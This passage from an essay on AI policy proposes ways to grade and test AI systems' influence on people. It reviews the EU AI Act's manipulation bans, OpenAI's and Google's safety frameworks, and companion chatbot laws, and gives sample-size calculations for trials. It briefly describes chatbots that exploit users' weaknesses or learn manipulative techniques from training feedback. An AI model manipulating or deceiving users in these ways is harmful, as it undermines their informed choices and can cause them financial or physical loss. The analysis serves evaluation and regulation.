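Outcomes are the most natural basis for grading risk, but experimenters can't ethically cause serious harm to find out whether a product is dangerous. Evaluators can measure such harm once people are using the product, but by then it may be too late to protect some of them.

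Capability tests are easier to run in advance. They are particularly useful for models that many companies will adapt, because the developer cannot foresee every use. But they measure what a model can do under particular instructions, not how people will use it. For example, a model's ability to explain a medicine clearly could also help someone sell a fake one.

Vulnerability can make an influence that seems minor dangerous. *Enslaving Minds* discusses the exploitation of mental vulnerabilities in connection with freedom of thought, and the scam email to a widow shows that such a vulnerability can be temporary. A developer that tried to detect every user's weaknesses would hold the information a manipulator needs. Testing products on volunteers from vulnerable groups, with suitable support, would often be safer.

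Intent is difficult to apply to AI itself, so McKenna suggests looking at the intentions of the people who supply the technology. That would help with the bank's chatbot, whose instructions would show that the bank aimed to sell its own funds, but not with a recommender system that fills a teenager's feed with posts about self-harm without anyone intending it. A similar problem arises in free-speech law, and Kendrick (2014) discusses specific intent and unintentional speech harms separately.

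Shen and colleagues combine several of these ideas in a two-stage framework. They first ask whether an influence is manipulative, based on how hidden it is and whether it exploits a person's vulnerabilities. They then ask whether it is wrong, based on whether it benefits the user or serves competing interests. The user's interests and competing ones can be hard to weigh against each other. For example, an AI that nudged people away from risky investments might benefit society while overriding one saver's carefully considered choice.

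### A combined rule

Depth and expected harm are more useful together than either is alone, because evaluators can use depth to choose what kind of test an output needs and expected harm to decide how strict that test should be.

| How the output influences people | Kind of test |
|---|---|
| Facts and arguments | Check the claims, and see whether the AI argues as effectively for false conclusions as for true ones |
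| Wording or selection, including feeds | Compare users' choices with those of people who saw a fuller account or a random selection |
| Emotion | Check whether the feeling fits the recipient's actual situation |
| Trust built up over time | Give new and long-term users the same good and bad advice |
| Fabricated sights or memories | Test whether people still mistake the fabrication for reality days later |

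An output that worked in several ways would need several tests. Evaluators would account for personalisation by running the relevant test with and without the user's personal information, so it would not need its own row.

A regulator could then set levels of strictness. For example, a product that might mislead fewer than 1,000 people could need only a small trial by its developer. For 1,000 to 10,000 people, the developer might have to recruit several thousand participants and survey them again a month later. Above 10,000, an outside team might repeat the trial, and the developer might also have to monitor the product after release. Assuming similar harm per person, the factual campaign would get the strictest test and the immersive one the middle level. If both reached the same number of people, the immersive campaign would have the higher expected harm, so the original conclusion is right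 when reach and harm per person are equal, but not in general.

This would also make evasion less rewarding. The savings app could replace its frightening video with a list of facts to face a different kind of test, but that test would be no less strict if the list reached as many people and misled them as often.

A rule based on expected harm alone would still permit some wrongs. Douglas thinks the housemate wrongs Lucien even though the current makes him happier, so the rule would also have to require consent to influences that bypass reason. It could exempt trivial effects, much as Douglas doubts that waving a hand near someone's arm and making the hairs quiver infringes a right.

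Human-rights law offers a model for keeping these judgements separate. Ligthart explains that taking a cheek swab without consent infringes a person's bodily integrity, even though it is brief and usually painless. But this right is qualified, so a state may justify an infringement that is necessary and proportionate, such as taking blood for DNA analysis in a criminal investigation. By contrast, Ligthart and colleagues describe freedom from impermissible alteration of one's thoughts as absolute. A ban on every output above a certain depth would also allow no exceptions, so it could prohibit useful therapy along with abuse.

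The rule's main practical weakness is that developers would have to estimate a product's reach before release and would have a financial reason to guess low. A regulator could require a new test whenever the number of users passed the estimate. If the immersive campaign grew from 10,000 people to 200,000 and remained as effective, it would leave 54,000 people misled instead of 2,700 and would move to the strictest level.

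## How current rules and laboratory tests grade influence

The main laws and laboratory policies on AI influence are based on the technique, the likely harm, how persuasive a model can be, or the type of product, rather than on the five grades.

### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025. It bans AI systems that manipulate people into significantly harmful decisions. A company that breaks it risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. According to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), the ban has four conditions:

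1. Someone puts the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The technique aims to distort people's behaviour materially, or has that effect. It must appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision, so that they make one they would not otherwise have made.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

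All four conditions must hold, and it must be plausible that the technique caused the behaviour and the behaviour caused the harm. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

A subliminal technique influences people who remain unaware of the influence, how it works, or what it does to their decisions. The Commission's examples include flashed images and masked sounds, but also misdirecting people's attention and altering their sense of time. This definition is broader than the usual scientific one, which covers only stimuli too faint to notice. Read literally, it might cover a feed whose users see every post but do not notice how the order affects them.

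Techniques are purposefully manipulative if they are designed, or objectively aim, to influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy. Examples include background sounds that make users anxious and messages tailored to a person's weaknesses. No human has to intend the manipulation, since a system may learn such techniques from its training data or from people's ratings of its replies. A technique can also qualify if people notice it but cannot resist it, which answers Klenk's objection that some manipulation is overt.

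Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information with the aim or effect of deceiving people. A chatbot's accidental errors may not count, especially if its provider has warned users about them, added safeguards and kept it out of sensitive areas such as health and elections.

### Lawful persuasion

The ban does not cover lawful persuasion. According to the European Commission, a persuader is open about its aims, gives people relevant and accurate information, and helps them evaluate it. Persuasion may appeal to emotions as well as reason, so a health warning is not suspect just because it is frightening. Advertising is not inherently manipulative either, even when AI personalises it.

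Consent matters too. The Commission's example is a language course that uses subliminal techniques to help people learn faster. The course is not manipulative if the provider discloses the techniques and learners freely agree to them.

This is closer to a test of reason-sensitivity than to the five-grade scale, because it allows emotional and personalised messages that leave people able to judge for themselves. It is harder to apply to a chatbot that makes dozens of accurate claims in fifteen minutes, because the information may all be relevant but the user has little time to evaluate it.

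### How harm decides the case

A suspicious technique is enough to get a system examined, but whether the ban applies usually depends on the likely harm, as several of the Commission's examples show.

| AI system | Technique | Likely harm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy chatbot that steers users away from smoking | Subliminal | Temporary discomfort, outweighed by better health | Not banned |
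| Security training that imitates phishing attacks | Manipulative and deceptive | Nothing significant | Not banned |
| Well-being chatbot that exploits users' weaknesses to make them exercise without rest or water | Manipulative | A heart attack or other serious illness | Banned, even if the provider did not intend it |
| Chatbot that imitates a relative's voice to run a scam | Deceptive | Serious financial loss | Banned |

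Article 5(1)(a) therefore offers little protection against process harm alone. If an app secretly played faint sounds that cheered up someone like Lucien, Douglas would probably think the app had wronged that person, but the ban would not apply unless significant harm was likely. The ban also doesn't apply to outcome harm from an honest argument, such as a saver's loss after accepting a fair case for the risky fund.

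The Act does not define significant harm. The Commission suggests considering how severe the harm is, its context, whether effects accumulate, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, how long it lasts and whether it is reversible. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial.

Scale counts, but the Commission adds that the effects on individuals should always be significant. In the invented rumour campaigns, losses of $50 per person from the factual campaign might be too small for a ban, however large the total, while losses of $1,000 per person from the immersive campaign are more likely to qualify.

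Other EU law covers some of the smaller harms. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive does not require significant harm, and the Court of Justice has held that even accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts a consumer's decision. A one-sided list of true facts about a fund could therefore breach the directive without meeting Article 5's conditions.

### Exploiting vulnerable people

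Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit weaknesses stemming from a person's age, disability or particular social or economic circumstances. The ban applies only if there is a material distortion of behaviour and significant harm, but the system need not impair the person's ability to make an informed decision. The European Commission explains that these people may already be less able to make one.

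One of its examples is a toy that rewards a child for increasingly dangerous challenges, such as climbing furniture or handling sharp objects. Another is an algorithm that advertises predatory loans to people in poor areas who are desperate for money.

Article 5(1)(b) covers a narrow list of vulnerabilities. Temporary unemployment and heavy debt can count, but loneliness does not, because anyone may experience it. For the same reason, the scam email to a widow would probably not fall under this provision because of her grief alone, though it might because of her age. The email could still fall under Article 5(1)(a) because it is deceptive.

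### The Code of Practice

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act applies to particular AI systems and uses. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, also covers how people could misuse the most capable models. Signing the code is voluntary and helps developers show that they comply with the Act.

The Code requires signatories to assess four systemic risks: harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Harmful manipulation here means strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers. It can involve persuasion as well as deception and personalised targeting, so a developer can't ignore a model's persuasive ability just because its arguments would be lawful under Article 5.

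### OpenAI's persuasion scale

OpenAI once graded models by comparing them with human persuaders, using a scale in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). The last column shows what OpenAI would allow if a model still had a given score after safeguards.

| Level | What the model can produce | What OpenAI would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Content about as persuasive as a low-quality article | Release |
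| Medium | Content about as persuasive as a typical newspaper opinion piece, or a conversation with a randomly chosen person | Release |
| High | Content as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent" | Further development, but not release |
| Critical | Content that could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest | Neither |

OpenAI reasoned that strong persuasion is normally rare because it takes a lot of human effort, while a model could make it almost effortless. The scale therefore measured how persuasive a model was, not how deeply it acted on the recipient's mind, so a model could reach the high level by explaining things honestly or by frightening people.

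The step from medium to high is also very large. In the 2026 debating contest, AI was more persuasive than elite debaters, so it was clearly more persuasive than a randomly chosen person. But winning typed conversations about policy does not show that it could change a whole country's politics, so it is hard to say which level such a model should get.

OpenAI removed persuasion from its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. Under the revised framework (2025), OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not fit these criteria, though it did not go through them one by one. It also argued that many of the problems persuasion raises need society-wide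 solutions.

The last criterion is probably the hardest for persuasion to meet. Most of the change in opinion after an AI conversation fades within months, and corrections worked well in the conspiracy experiments. A swung election would be much harder to undo, but it might not cause damage on the scale OpenAI requires.

Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, fairly describe the framework as no longer treating mass manipulation as a critical risk, but OpenAI still addresses the subject in other ways. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists three, none of which is a capability threshold that could stop a release: the Model Spec (OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave), limits on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

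OpenAI has since returned manipulation to its list of risks because the EU's Code required the company to address it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out three tiers each for cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and loss of control. It sets no tiers for harmful manipulation and says only that the approach is exploratory. OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may deal with influence operations better than testing models beforehand.

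More changes are likely. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI announced a rewrite of the Preparedness Framework on 18 August 2026, for reasons that concerned hacking, not persuasion. OpenAI was still applying the existing framework to its new model in *Path to Astra*, published two weeks later. It has also updated the Model Spec, including its treatment of sycophancy, but Mowshowitz (2026) finds in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the new version is similar to the old in philosophy and practice.

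### Google's capability level

In September 2025, Google announced a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). A model that reaches this level could pose a risk of severe harm without extra safeguards.

Under version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts". The change must happen during interactions with the model, and it must be reasonable to expect additional severe harm compared with a world without generative AI. The definition combines an effect on people with harm, as Article 5 does, but it concerns what a model could do if someone misused it.

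The definition does not specify how many percentage points would be substantial, and Google calls the level exploratory. In April 2026 Google added lower "tracked" levels for some other risks, to catch less extreme dangers earlier, but it added none for manipulation. No level would therefore cover a model that was good at manipulating people but not good enough to cause severe harm.

Google would have to prepare a safety case before publicly releasing a model that reached the critical level. A safety case is a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The assessment could consider the size of the release, so reach matters here, as in the rumour example.

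Google and OpenAI agree that society can partly defend itself against manipulation. OpenAI used this as a reason to handle persuasion outside its framework. Google uses it only to argue against very costly security for the model, and keeps the capability test. Google's position is more convincing, because society can prepare better if it knows how persuasive the models are.

Other laboratories have been more cautious about setting thresholds. In October 2024, Anthropic left persuasion out of the commitments in its Responsible Scaling Policy because it thought the capability was not understood well enough. Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological threats, but not persuasion. Anthropic's later severity scale for Claude conversations grades what happens in use and does not set conditions for release.

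### Rules for companion chatbots

California and China have made rules for one channel of influence, relationships with chatbots. California's SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person might think it was human, and must have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break. An earlier version of the bill targeted unpredictable rewards that encourage heavy use, but legislators removed that part.

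China's rules took effect on 15 July 2026, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026). They apply to services that simulate a human personality and way of thinking to provide continuing emotional interaction. The rules require safety assessments, measures against addiction, and extra protection for minors and elderly people, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). Xinhua's *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026) reports that providers may not generate content for minors that encourages unsafe behaviour or triggers extreme emotional responses.

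Regulators can apply rules like these without first measuring how much a product changes anyone's mind, but it can be hard to decide which products the rules cover. China's rules exclude customer service, for example, but the saver's assistant began by giving practical help and became a confidant over two months. A company could also market a companion as a productivity tool.

Disclosure and break reminders address only some of the risk. In the month-long British trial, people became attached to a chatbot they knew was an AI through short weekday conversations that would never have triggered a three-hour reminder. China's broader approach might detect more of this attachment, depending on what providers have to measure in their safety assessments.

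### Matching tests to grades

The combined rule would specify a separate test for each kind of influence, but none of these schemes does. The five grades would then have the following tests, each of which misses something different.

| Grade | Test | What evaluators would do | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Factual report or argument | Accuracy audit | Check a sample of claims, including when the AI argues for false conclusions | A one-sided choice of true facts |
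| 2. Framing | Frame swap | Give random groups different but equally accurate versions and compare their choices | Facts missing from every version |
| 3. Emotional appeal | Cue count | Count appeals to fear, guilt and urgency, then check whether each fits the recipient's situation | Whether anyone changes their mind |
| 4. Personalised influence | Long trial | Follow users for weeks, with and without personalisation, and vary the quality of the advice | Rare harms, and users who drop out |
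| 5. Immersive influence | Perceptual test | Ask people days later what they saw and whether it was real | Influence from scenes that people know are simulated |

The first three tests need fairly little human work because a language model can do much of the checking and counting, though showing that a frame swap affects people requires human participants. Developers could repeat these tests with each new version of a model. The last two take more of people's time because they must measure how long an effect lasts. A false memory that lasts ten minutes may matter much less than one that lasts a month.

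The tests also provide evidence for different parts of the EU's ban. A cue count can show that a system uses a suspicious technique, and a frame swap or long trial can show that it changes people's decisions. None of them directly establishes significant harm. To establish that, evaluators would have to track what people lose or suffer as a result, or estimate it from other evidence.

### How many people a test needs

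The number of participants depends mainly on the size of the effect that evaluators want to detect. Suppose they measure agreement on a scale from 0 to 100, and people's scores have a standard deviation (a measure of their typical spread) of 25 points. They want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none. For two groups of equal size, the standard formula is:

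People per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² / *d*² ≈ 9,800 / *d*²

Here *d* is the effect in percentage points. The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms, and the 0.84 comes from the 80% chance of detection.

| Effect to detect | People per group | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 10 pp, about the effect of one political conversation with an AI | 98 | 196 |
| 1 pp | 9,800 | 19,600 |
| 0.43 pp, the average benefit of personalisation in the British experiments | 53,000 | 106,000 |

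Because the formula divides by the square of the effect, detecting an effect one-tenth as large takes 100 times as many people. A trial with 200 participants could detect the influence of an ordinary persuasive chatbot but would almost certainly miss the contribution of personalisation. Finding no significant difference between a personalised chatbot and a plain one in such a trial would be very weak evidence that personalisation was harmless.

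Evaluators need fewer participants if they ask for people's opinions beforehand and adjust for the answers. If the correlation between the first and second answers is 0.8, they need only 1 − 0.8² = 36% as many people. Detecting a difference of 0.43 points then requires about 19,000 people per group instead of 53,000. This probably helps explain how Hackenburg and colleagues could measure such a small benefit with about 77,000 participants across many conditions.

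Other features of a good test require more participants. The reason-sensitivity test needs a treated group and a control group of people who have good reason to agree, and another two groups of people who do not. To detect a 10-point difference between the treatment's effects on these two kinds of people, evaluators would need 196 people in each of the four groups, or 784 in total, without adjusting for earlier answers. A long trial would need to recruit more people to allow for dropouts. If only 31% finished, as in the Italian debates, evaluators would need to start with about 2,500 people to end up with 784.

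Rare harms are much harder to find. A 20-point change in 1% of users could appear as an average effect of only 0.2 points, and a simple comparison of averages would need about 245,000 people per group to detect an effect that small. A study of vulnerable volunteers could be far smaller if the developer knew whom to recruit.

This partly supports OpenAI's preference for monitoring after release, when a popular chatbot has enough users to reveal rare problems. But tests for large effects need only a few hundred people, so there is no reason to skip them before release. Monitoring also needs a comparison group, because some users will become distressed or deluded for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. A developer could create one by giving a new feature to a random half of its users first, preferably after asking for their consent, which Facebook did not do in 2012.
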